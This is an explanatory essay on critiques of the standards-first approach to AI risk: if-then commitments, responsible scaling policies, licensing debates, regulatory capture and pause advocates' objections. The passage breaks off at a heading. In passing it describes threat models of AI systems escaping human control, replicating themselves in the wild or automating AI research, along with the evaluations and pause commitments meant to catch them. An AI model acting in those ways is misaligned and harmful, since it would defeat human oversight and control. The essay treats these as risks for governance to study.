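# Critiques of standards-first AI risk strategy: entrenching incumbents and legitimizing scaling

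## The standards-and-monitoring strategy and the two charges against it

The standards-first strategy aims to reduce catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI). Its supporters want AI developers to agree on safety standards, test their models against them and hold back any model that fails. Developers would do this voluntarily at first, and later because the law requires it. A group of philanthropists and researchers began promoting the strategy in 2023 because they were concerned that future models might help people build biological weapons or escape human control. Several leading companies adopted versions of it within about a year.

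Critics have brought two main charges. The first, entrenchment, is that safety rules protect leading companies from new or smaller rivals. The second, legitimation, is that safety standards make further scaling (training ever more capable models with more computing power and data) look acceptable, and so weaken demands to stop it. The two charges need different evidence, and either could be true without the other.

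### From a test to a decision

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause a catastrophe. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gave an early account of how such tests might govern a company's conduct. Its rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misused it or that it misbehaved by itself. Test results would inform decisions about training, release and security. A sufficiently worrying result should delay a planned training run or pause one under way.

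An if-then commitment turns a result into a decision. It is a promise that if a model reaches a stated level of ability (a capability threshold), stated safeguards must be in place before work continues. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives an example in which the threshold is the ability to coach a malicious person without deep expertise so that they have a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. If a model can do that, its developer may release it only in a form from which a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice. The developer must also protect the model's weights (its trained parameters) well enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or even store it, which in practice means pausing development once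 the warning signs appear.

Below the threshold, the commitment requires little beyond testing. This is much of its appeal, because people can sign it whether they expect the dangerous ability next year or never.

The testing is difficult because nobody can run the ideal experiment, which would be to give novices a model and see whether they could make a real weapon. Developers use substitutes, from laboratory work on a harmless stand-in to written questions on chemistry and biology, and most of these are easier than the real task. A model that fails them is probably far from the threshold, but passing them doesn't show that a model is close. Testers might also miss abilities that different prompts, better tools or a little extra training would bring out. Karnofsky therefore suggested a buffer, with safeguards introduced when a model nears the threshold rather than after it has plainly crossed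 it. He doubted that anyone could ever fully rule out a dangerous ability.

According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. Supporters of the strategy can cite these releases as evidence that the commitment worked, while pause advocates can object that the companies still released the models despite this uncertainty.

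A responsible scaling policy is a company's published set of if-then commitments. The name came from the AI company Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that tests models, in 2023. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated documents of this general kind in 2025.

### Karnofsky's playbook

Holden Karnofsky made the fullest early argument for building a whole strategy on such commitments. He cofounded Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. He was its co-chief executive when he announced, in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* (2023), that he would step away to work directly on AI safety, starting with standards. That June he published *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023).

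Karnofsky chose the word "playbook" over "plan." He used "plan" for situations in which failure is nearly certain unless several difficult things all go right. He thought the world had a real chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe even without much further effort, so measures that helped a little were worth having. This explains why he tolerated imperfect standards. He listed four interventions: research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their designers intend), standards and monitoring, a successful but careful AI company, and information security. He also disclosed that he was married to the president of Anthropic, which was a candidate for the careful AI company.

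The standards part of the playbook is a causal chain that begins when somebody drafts a voluntary standard, which may be "very hacky and imperfect". Under Karnofsky's sample standard, if a model seems able to do everything it would need to replicate itself in the wild, its developer must not release it or scale up significantly without strong assurances of security and alignment. Reputable outsiders would try to break into the company's systems, and the company would publicly explain why it believed the model was aligned.

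Several top laboratories then announce that they will comply. Karnofsky did not need them all to mean well. Some might, while others might want good publicity, or might think regulation inevitable and "hope to legitimize approaches to it that they can gain experience with". That last motive is very close to what critics would call the problem.

Once a few leaders have signed, staying out begins to look odd, and holdouts get worse reputations and find it harder to attract staff and customers. Karnofsky based this on the campaign for farm animal welfare, in which companies that had refused to change their practices found it much harder to keep refusing after others gave way. He expanded on the comparison that July in an interview, Wiblin and Harris's *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (2023). When the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, doubted that Meta would join voluntarily, Karnofsky replied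 that a standard did not need everyone at the start, and that even a few years of compliance by the leaders alone would change what those companies worked on. He pointed to large drug companies, for which proving safety to the regulator may matter more than inventing new drugs.

Compliance also creates work for people who write standards, design tests and audit the results. In 2023 this profession barely existed; Shevlane and colleagues called the supply of outside auditors "under-developed". Karnofsky had been advising ARC Evals, the testing group that became METR, and the experience had made him more cautious. He told Wiblin and Harris that a laboratory knows far more about its models than any auditor does, and may have many versions of each. It is also not obvious how much "bigger" a new model must be before it needs testing again. He had concluded that the field was not ready for a detailed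 standard, and that it might have to begin by asking companies to propose their own tests and stopping points. This was sensible given how little was known, but it meant that companies would write the first drafts of the rules meant to restrain them.

Government regulation is the last step in the strategy. Karnofsky expected that officials who decided to regulate AI would hire from this new profession and copy its frameworks, since governments generally prefer to adopt what already works. The standards would then become harder to evade, perhaps because auditors would have official authority to declare a system unsafe. The United States and other governments might also enforce the standards abroad, by methods ranging from threats of sanctions to cyberwarfare. Building a dangerous system would still be possible, but difficult and risky, and the general slowdown would push more money into alignment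 research.

In September 2024 Karnofsky guessed that policymakers might have commitments practical enough to turn into regulation in as little as two years or so. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found, a few jurisdictions had begun to write some of the practices into law, but most remained voluntary. The practices therefore reached governments roughly on his schedule, though this doesn't show whether they were weakened along the way.

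### Why the money mattered

Karnofsky's strategy carried unusual weight among the many published for AI safety in 2023 because the organisation he had helped to run could pay for parts of it. Most of the organisation's money has come from the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that it had given away $7 billion by September 2026 across all its causes, which include global health and animal welfare.

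Spending on AI safety was small compared with that sum. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), published just before the organisation changed its name from Open Philanthropy, estimated that philanthropists spent about 20 times as much on climate risk in 2023 ($9 billion to $15 billion) as on AI safety and security in 2024. That implies philanthropic spending of $450 million to $750 million a year across the field. The article described Open Philanthropy and its largest funding partner as "a concentrated share" of the total and called for other donors who could correct its blind spots.

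Some of the organisation's money went directly into the chain, through Cybench and LAB-Bench, two sets of tests that evaluators use to check models for hacking and biological abilities before release. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen listed the if-then structure among the policy work the organisation valued, but noted that it had funded only some of the items on the list. They also said that it supported experts who disagreed with it and with each other, citing two papers from groups it had funded that gave conflicting evidence on whether language models raise the risk of a biological attack. Still, in a field this small, one funder's view of which approaches are promising has considerable influence over who gets to work on what.

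The funder had not always been confident about regulation either. In 2020 its head of AI governance grants, Muehlhauser, wrote in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* that he did not know whether tighter rules in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk or increase it by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards.

### The weaknesses Karnofsky conceded

Karnofsky granted in the playbook that any plausible standard would be "squishy" and open to gaming. A company could pick a lenient auditor, or follow the letter of a rule against scaling while breaking its spirit. It could also abandon the standard altogether, and the worst consequence would be having to say so. He argued that gameable rules still change behaviour, because they make it more awkward and embarrassing to release a model that nobody can show to be safe.

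Karnofsky took more seriously the danger that standards would slow careful developers while careless ones overtook them. He named this when Wiblin and Harris asked for the best objection to his approach. He thought careless companies might struggle to recruit, and that regulation might eventually bind them too. A standard could also include an escape clause that released its signatories when a rival outside the standard came close to building something equally dangerous. Wiblin objected that the most reckless company could then set the pace for everybody. Karnofsky did not really deny this, but asked what the alternative was.

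A footnote to the playbook contains a sharper version of the worry, from the researcher Carl Shulman. Campaigns against nuclear power and genetically modified crops cut adoption by more than half, and the countries that carried on did not take over the world's food or electricity supply. AI is different if its effective computing power grows fourfold each year, because a defector with one-sixteenth of the leaders' resources then needs only two years to reach their present position. By that arithmetic, a standard that some developers evade delays AI by months, which helps only if researchers solve something in the meantime.

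Karnofsky's concession that companies adopting safety standards might fall behind careless rivals seems to conflict with the charge of entrenchment, which is that the same companies will pull further ahead. The two could both be right at different stages. While a standard is voluntary, only the companies that sign it bear its costs. Once it becomes law, every company bears them, and the advantage shifts to those that can best afford to comply.

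### What would make each charge true

Entrenchment is a claim about competition, so the evidence for it has to come largely from smaller developers. It would have to show that compliance burdens them more than the leaders, and that some drop out, release less or never start as a result. A fall in the number of developers is weak evidence by itself, because training the most capable models is so expensive that few companies could compete even without rules. A better test compares developers just above and just below a law's compute threshold, the amount of training computation at which its duties begin.

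Regulatory capture, in which an industry bends rules or regulators to its own benefit at the public's expense, is one route to entrenchment. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes AI as especially prone to it because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and officials who know they lack expertise turn to those companies for it. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the process "need not be a corrupt one". In the last step of Karnofsky's chain, governments borrow people and frameworks from a profession that grew up around the leading laboratories. This gives governments expertise, but it is also how capture happens. The risk depends heavily on who pays the experts, which is an argument for philanthropic money and also a reason to examine where that money comes from.

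Entrenchment can happen without capture, because an honest regulator may write a rule whose fixed costs only large companies can afford. Capture may also produce a rule so weak that it burdens nobody, and the worry then is that the rule legitimizes scaling.

The legitimation charge is that people would have demanded stricter limits on AI development if the standard did not exist. If this is true, company executives and officials should be citing the standard when they reject a pause or a stricter law, and legislators should be treating it as the most they can ask for. Companies that reach their own thresholds should be finding ways to continue scaling, for instance by rewriting the thresholds. The charge is difficult to test because nobody can observe what would have happened without the standard. If a pause was never politically possible, the standard did not prevent one. Public acceptance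 of scaling is also justified if the safeguards are adequate, so the criticism holds only where the public accepts more scaling than the safeguards make safe.

Safety-washing is the crudest way for that to happen. It means presenting an activity as safer than it is through policies, tests or language that change little. But a company that tests honestly and misses a danger can reassure the public just as effectively.

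The two charges are distinct, as two extreme cases show. A law that stopped all frontier training would not legitimize further scaling, whatever its effect on competition. A weak voluntary standard might do a great deal to make scaling respectable, but it would cost developers too little to entrench anyone that way. It could still favour the leaders through reputation, if customers came to treat signing it as a mark of quality. A strict licensing system, in which developers need government permission to train or release a model, could be open to both charges if the large laboratories always obtained their licences.

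The remedies for the two charges also conflict. Lighter duties help developers who cannot afford to comply, but they give pause advocates more reason to say that the standard merely legitimizes scaling. Tougher tests weaken that objection but make compliance harder for small developers. Lawmakers can ease the conflict by applying strict duties only to the largest developers, which spares small companies most of the cost. They must still decide whether passing the tests should entitle a large developer to keep scaling.

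## 2023: AI ethics researchers warn of regulatory capture

The charge of entrenchment took shape in the spring of 2023, shortly before Karnofsky published his playbook. AI ethics researchers, who study harms such as biased decisions, surveillance and the mistreatment of workers, first directed it at two other proposals: a pause in training and a government licence to build advanced AI. Licensing bears on the standards-first strategy because it is one way to make voluntary tests compulsory, and it could require everyone else to adopt the leading laboratories' practices before entering the field.

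### The pause letter and the authors it cited

In an open letter dated 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks, called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 31,000 people eventually signed. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major on the risks of building ever larger language models. According to the AI Now Institute, a research centre that studies the power of technology companies, Gebru and Mitchell had led Google's ethical AI team until the company forced them out over the paper.

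Several researchers objected to being cited in the letter. Mitchell complained in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters, and that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. Elon Musk had signed the letter, and his foundation was a major donor to the institute. Gebru, Bender and colleagues responded more fully on 31 March in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause” letter* (2023). They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but complained that talk of "powerful digital minds" drew attention to imaginary systems and away from companies that were already exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power.

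Gebru and colleagues wanted laws that would require developers to disclose their training data and model designs and hold them responsible for what their products produce. They also wanted a say for the people whom AI already affects, such as gig workers and artists, and did not trust academics with financial ties to Silicon Valley to speak for them. They described the race to build larger models as a series of choices made for profit, which regulation could change. They rejected the letter's reasons for stopping but did not rule out making companies stop.

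### Licensing reaches the Senate

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), he suggested that the government might require licences and tests for developing and releasing models above "a threshold of capabilities". Senator Lindsey Graham, comparing them to nuclear power plants, asked whether AI tools should need a licence. Altman replied that OpenAI had been calling for this, and agreed that an agency should be able to revoke the licence.

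The industry was divided. Christina Montgomery of IBM told Graham that she didn't think AI needed its own agency, and argued for regulating particular uses instead. She softened this position somewhat under later questioning.

People at the hearing also saw the danger of capture. When Senator Peter Welch asked what could go wrong with an agency, Altman answered that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that Congress should not impose burdens that his company could handle and a smaller one couldn't. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who supported an agency, named regulatory capture and described rules that work like greenwashing and achieve nothing except keeping out the little players. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, warned that companies would "run circles" around an agency that lacked money and scientific expertise. Marcus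 still feared rules that would entrench incumbents and do too little for humanity when he wrote *Two models of AI oversight* soon afterwards.

The objection came from more than one political side. That same week, the free-market group Americans for Prosperity called the proposal Altman's "regulatory moat" in *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products*.

Licensing still gained support. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a July policy paper, argued that voluntary certification would probably not be enough to ensure compliance with safety standards, and suggested requiring licences to deploy advanced models, and perhaps to develop them, as one remedy. Inside Privacy (2023) reported that on 8 September Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley announced a legislative framework whose first item was a licensing regime. According to DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or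 "high risk" AI models* (2023), the regime would cover "sophisticated general purpose AI models (e.g. GPT-4)" and models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition.

An independent oversight body would audit companies that applied for licences. Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI* explained that the framework would also let people sue AI companies that breached their privacy or violated their civil rights, and would deny those companies the legal shield that protects websites from liability for what users post. A year later, AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws and proposals, still listed the framework as not enacted.

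### Attention, authorship and the licence itself

Critics in 2023 often combined three logically independent claims: that warnings of catastrophe divert attention from present harms, that companies and their allies write the rules, and that licensing entrenches the companies already in the lead.

After the Senate hearing, Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, told The Verge that industry figures use talk of future machines smarter than people to "position accountability right out into the future". *Nature*'s editors made a similar complaint. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay that disagrees with them, quotes their advice to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". In another interview, which the AI Now Institute republished, West said that OpenAI's calls for regulation always came with a qualifier, such as a threshold that a model must exceed, that excluded everything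 the company was already selling.

She was right about how thresholds work, but this is a fault only if lawmakers treat if-then commitments as a substitute for rules on current products, and the design doesn't force them to.

West linked companies' influence over AI rules to their access to lawmakers. In comments republished by the AI Now Institute, she argued that Altman's friendly reception in the Senate reflected the success of private events such as his dinner with lawmakers, and that executives were encouraging Congress to believe AI was too difficult for it to understand. She also criticized the emphasis on audits in the Senate leadership's plans, saying in another interview on the institute's site that audits would leave "under-resourced third parties" to police multibillion-dollar companies. Her criticism of audits applies directly to the standards-first strategy, which depends on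 the outside testers whose weakness Karnofsky had conceded.

The claim about licensing rests partly on how concentrated the industry already was. In its April 2023 report, the AI Now Institute cited an estimate that the computing needed to train one Google model cost $20 million. It argued that the big companies would keep their lead even if costs fell, because they had the expertise and a head start. By that argument, licensing might preserve an advantage they already had.

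West objected to licensing for a different reason. She expected it to become a "superficial checkbox exercise", in which companies got their licences and carried on as usual, without facing real liability when their systems went wrong. Her objection is closer to the charge of legitimation, because she feared that licences would be too easy to get.

### Politico's investigation

In October, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), a Politico investigation, added names and sums to the critics' suspicions by describing how Open Philanthropy's money had reached the offices and think tanks that were shaping AI policy.

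In 2022, Open Philanthropy effectively created the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, and set aside nearly $3 million for what became its first group of fellows. Bordelon found that Horizon was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer was relying on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow who worked on AI or biosecurity. Blumenthal, the co-author of the licensing framework, also had a Horizon fellow, who had come to Congress directly from OpenAI.

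This was legal under a 1970 law that lets nonprofits pay for staff in government, and other organisations ran similar fellowships. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, still called it a conflict of interest. He thought congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funders had specific policy interests.

Larger sums went to research organisations. RAND, a think tank that has long advised the government, received $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend both sums. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had received $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) put Open Philanthropy's total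 spending on preventing harm from future AI at more than $330 million.

People at both organisations favoured licensing. Jeff Alstott, an information scientist at RAND, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic group, on 19 April. He wanted requirements that would "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI, and wrote that he had already shared the document with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He added that it was not a RAND report and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. A RAND spokesman told Bordelon that Alstott had asked for secrecy because the document wasn't final, and that funders had no influence over RAND's analysis. Matheny had also recommended licensing to a House committee. In September he joined the trust that Anthropic set up to help govern the company.

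In testimony that June, CSET's director also raised the possibility of licensing AI software. After Blumenthal and Hawley published their framework, CSET wrote that it hoped its work would continue to inform such proposals.

Open Philanthropy had links to the companies beyond Karnofsky's marriage to Anthropic's president. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz, its main donor, took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and Open Philanthropy's Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's four-member board.

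Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Bordelon that licensing would strengthen existing monopolies because only some companies could accommodate it, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were two of the likely winners. She also thought the focus on extinction would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the catastrophic scenarios "speculative science fiction" and wanted to know what they were based on and how likely they were. He also worried that Congress might focus on AI only once, and briefly, and he did not want it to use that time on the wrong problem.

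### Open Philanthropy's answer

Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, told Bordelon that it was misguided to think the organisation, its funders or its grantees were acting for financial gain. The 2017 grant to OpenAI had been for safety work and had bought no shares, and Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. In a separate statement, Moskovitz promised to put any returns from his Anthropic investment back into philanthropy. Levine also said that Open Philanthropy had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the Horizon fellows, and that many of its AI policy grantees did not particularly share its concern about catastrophe.

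The denial of personal greed is believable, and Moskovitz's promise makes it more so, but some conflict of interest remains. A foundation whose donor has pledged his Anthropic profits to philanthropy will have more to give away if Anthropic prospers. People with colleagues and spouses at a company may also trust it more than an outsider would, even if they don't profit from it.

Levine argued that rules aimed at frontier models would impose costs specifically on companies that already had vast resources. Start-ups and independent researchers would gain a competitive advantage because they were building less dangerous systems, to which the rules need not apply.

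Levine and Raji seem to have had different rivals in mind. As Levine said, a start-up that makes modest products below the threshold avoids the burden. But one that hopes to overtake OpenAI must eventually cross the threshold and meet the same requirements with much less money. A frontier-only licence could therefore help most small companies while protecting the leaders from the few that might replace them.

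The strength of Levine's reply also depends on where lawmakers draw the line. Levine was defending rules for frontier models, while the only licensing framework backed by two senators also covered facial recognition, which small companies sell too. GPT-4 was close to the frontier in September 2023, but a threshold fixed at its level would catch more developers as training became cheaper. Levine's reply therefore gets weaker every year unless the threshold rises with the leading models.

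Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, publicly opposed the licensing policy that critics said would benefit his company. In June 2023 he tweeted that licensing "looks like picking winners", much the same objection that Raji made. His opposition complicates the critics' story because Anthropic is the company with perhaps the closest personal ties to Open Philanthropy. One cofounder's tweet does not establish the company's position, and Anthropic's spokespeople declined to comment on the record. Still, it is hard to believe that Alstott and Matheny were pushing for licensing on Anthropic's behalf if its cofounder was arguing against it.

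OpenAI fits the accusation better, at least in 2023. But by May 2025, Altman was giving the Senate testimony that Fortune (2025) described as "worlds away" from his earlier request for a licensing agency, and urging the country to keep doing what had worked. If licensing would have protected OpenAI from competitors, he seems to have stopped asking for that protection. Critics can explain this as well. Amba Kak, who helps lead the AI Now Institute, has argued that AI companies support some regulation when they can no longer oppose all of it, because it puts them in the "driver's seat". She may be right, but if a company's support for a rule and its opposition both count as self-interest, neither is much evidence of what the rule would do.

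Congress did not adopt the framework Raji was criticising, so nobody could test her prediction that its licences would entrench the leading companies.

### Whether the fellows changed the bills

Bordelon established that Horizon fellows had access to relevant offices and that their original funder had strong views, but he did not trace a provision of any bill to a fellow. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the Horizon fellow was helping with the licensing plans, and insisted that the senator made his own decisions. Heinrich's office gave a similar answer and said that senior staff supervised its fellow. Young's office said that its fellow, a biosecurity specialist, had little to do with AI policy.

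One would expect these answers whether or not the fellows mattered. Open Philanthropy told prospective fellows on a web page that they would be "drafting legislation", and two fellows attended a closed Senate forum on AI in September. To learn more about the fellows' influence, an investigator would need the drafts, or a comparison between offices that had fellows and similar ones that did not. *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, another Politico report, relied on more than half a dozen sceptical researchers who believed that the network was skewing how policymakers talked about AI safety. These researchers may have been well placed to notice, but they were also competing for the same policymakers' attention.

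The history of the licensing idea doesn't settle the matter either. Altman and Graham both argued for it at a public hearing four months before Blumenthal and Hawley published their framework, so Blumenthal hardly needed a fellow to bring it to him. But Alstott's proposal had reached dozens of congressional staffers a month before that hearing.

A funder seldom needs to change anyone's opinion, because it can fund people who already agree with it. Bordelon found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though the document also welcomed "ideological diversity" and required no particular worldview. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that it did not screen for belief in long-term AI risk or pursue particular policies. Even if that is true, Congress would still hear more from people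 who worry about catastrophe than it would have without the money.

Civil rights groups had begun to organise their own briefings for Congress, but Raji thought that Open Philanthropy's network was far more powerful. Technology companies also had plenty of influence. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, reported that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft had spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022 alone. Zwetsloot argued that Congress needed technical staff so that corporate lobbyists would not overpower it, and said he would prefer permanent employees to fellows.

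David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. This request is harder to dismiss, because it would be reasonable even if no fellow had ever changed any legislation. Zwetsloot did not say how much of Horizon's current funding came from Open Philanthropy, and Levine would not give a total beyond the initial grant.

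### Whether warnings of extinction crowd out present harms

The claim about attention is the easiest of the three to test. Two political scientists, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), tested part of it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most in the United States and the rest in Britain. Some participants read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were or how much they would matter.

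The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk. In the first experiment, they raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. They also raised ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points, rather than distracting people from it, although this effect was weaker in the third experiment. Participants in the third experiment thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

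One result favored the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The larger third experiment found no such drop. Its estimate was slightly positive and indistinguishable from zero. Hoes and Gilardi concluded that they had no consistent evidence of distraction.

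This is good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make the public stop caring about bias or misinformation. It is much weaker evidence about Congress. The participants rated each kind of risk on its own scale, so they could worry about all of them at once, and they answered shortly after reading a few headlines. A Senate committee can hold only a limited number of hearings, and Venkatasubramanian feared how it would use them.

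The evidence about lawmakers is thinner, but most of the US evidence does not support him. Blumenthal and Hawley's framework, which came from an office with a Horizon fellow, combined licences for powerful models with a right to sue over privacy and civil rights. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. Even the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, refused to choose between present and future harms. In *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, it and the youth group Encode Justice backed a tiered federal licensing system and argued that effective regulation could limit both.

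Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 is better evidence for the critics' case. Three of its four discussions of risk were about catastrophic dangers, and only one was about democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers defended this focus by saying that existing international and national processes were the best place to address present harms.

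## Late 2023: pause advocates say evaluation-based policies permit further scaling

AI ethics researchers thought Britain's summit spent too much time on catastrophe, but some of the people most worried about catastrophe were unhappy with it too. The British government had asked leading companies to describe how they would scale up their models responsibly, and these critics did not think anybody knew how to do that yet. They wanted development to stop and saw the companies' new policies as permission to continue.

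### The first responsible scaling policies

Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023. A week later METR, then called ARC Evals, explained what it thought every RSP should contain. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defines an RSP as a document in which a developer specifies what AI abilities it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would become too dangerous to keep deploying or scaling up its models without better protections.

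METR wanted developers to name the test results that would indicate further scaling was unsafe, describe the protections they needed, and explain how they would catch warning signs early. It also wanted them to be prepared to pause if they couldn't improve their protections in time. METR said outsiders should be able to check whether developers were keeping their promises, and developers should not change those promises hastily or in secret.

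METR's main example was a model that could help a terrorist make a biological weapon, much like the example Karnofsky published a year later. METR wanted the restrictions to cover the developer's own staff as well as its customers. It also said that a developer that could not yet keep malicious people from stealing the weights should not build more models with the same ability. METR suggested that a policy might commit the developer to pause indefinitely if a model could cause human extinction or automate AI research.

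METR also thought that, in some cases, a developer could keep scaling if it believed its rivals' scaling posed an unacceptable risk and had tried everything else to prevent it, including campaigning intensively for regulation. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was using this escape clause and that its scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky had discussed a similar clause with Wiblin in July. METR added the disclosure requirement, which would make the clause embarrassing to use, but the developer would still decide for itself when its rivals had become dangerous enough.

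Anthropic (2023) allowed itself a narrower exception. It could imagine loosening its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but only after consulting governments. When the company withdrew its commitment to pause in 2026, Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that it had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That condition is much looser than the emergency described in 2023.

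Anthropic's policy sorted models into AI safety levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. The company put Claude 2 at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it passed half of a set of tasks that tested for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic promised to test for level 3 every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing power. It set the tests to trigger early, with a sixfold safety buffer, so that a model that became more capable between tests should still not be dangerous.

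If a model reached a test's threshold before the level 3 safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It had not yet defined level 4, but committed to doing so before it trained a level 3 model.

Critics questioned how much of a pause this was. To keep training at level 3, Anthropic needed better security and a definition of level 4, and it could produce both whenever it chose to make the effort. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the policy, insisted that it did commit the company to pausing in some circumstances. But he granted that the commitment was fairly weak and that a lot depended on how Anthropic eventually defined level 4.

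### What the backers believed

The bluntest attack came from Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture and had been arguing publicly for a halt, and a coauthor who signed only as Gabe. They accused RSP supporters of lying. They had talked to investors, politicians and AI safety researchers, and wrote that too many of them privately thought work on artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system about as capable as a person at most things) should stop, but promoted RSPs because a halt seemed politically impossible. Leahy and Gabe considered this lying because it predictably gave everyone else a false idea of what the experts believed.

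Pause advocates also thought that responsible scaling policies (RSPs) were doing damage. When they asked for a halt, people told them that they were a minority even among those who feared AI, and that there was an acceptable way to continue scaling. By their account, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had used the company's policy to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. They made a similar complaint about the testing group ARC Evals, which had originally recommended RSPs as "a pragmatic middle ground" between people who wanted moratoriums and people who thought it was too early to worry.

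METR revised that wording on 26 October after hearing from readers. It replaced the reference to a middle ground with "broad appeal" and added that it did not intend RSPs as a substitute for regulation. It explained in a footnote that readers had worried it would seem to be recommending conditional pauses over an immediate pause, even if an immediate pause could be achieved globally and reliably. METR also changed its statement that adopting an RSP "should be" a strong signal that a developer would notice danger and react, so that it read "should ideally be".

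Leahy and Gabe had singled out Paul Christiano, who contributed much of the thinking behind RSPs, for his silence. They invited anyone who agreed with them in private to say so in public. Christiano and Karnofsky both published their views that October. Christiano thought the safest action in an ideal world would be to pause immediately. He thought a long, global and well-enforced pause that also covered some kinds of computing hardware would reduce the risk significantly. Karnofsky wrote that if it were up to him, the world would pause now. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI, or something about as bad, at 10 to 90 percent if developers built sufficiently advanced AI soon and on roughly their current course.

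So Leahy and Gabe were right about what two of the most important backers thought, but that doesn't settle whether the backers were lying. One of their readers replied that a person who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15, provided they don't hide that they would prefer $20. By that test, Christiano and Karnofsky were honest once they had published their views. The complaint is stronger for the weeks before, when the public case for RSPs barely indicated that the idea's main author would have felt safer with a pause.

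The criticism applies even more strongly to the companies' executives. Another reader recalled the Senate hearing in May, at which Blumenthal reminded Altman that he had once called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Blumenthal then asked about jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. Altman said that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world" only after Marcus objected that jobs were not Altman's worst fear. Amodei had implied in a podcast that the chance of disaster was between 10 and 25 percent, but left the figure out of his Senate testimony. A legislator who hears about safety tests without hearing those odds could easily conclude that the tests are enough.

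### No acceptable level of risk

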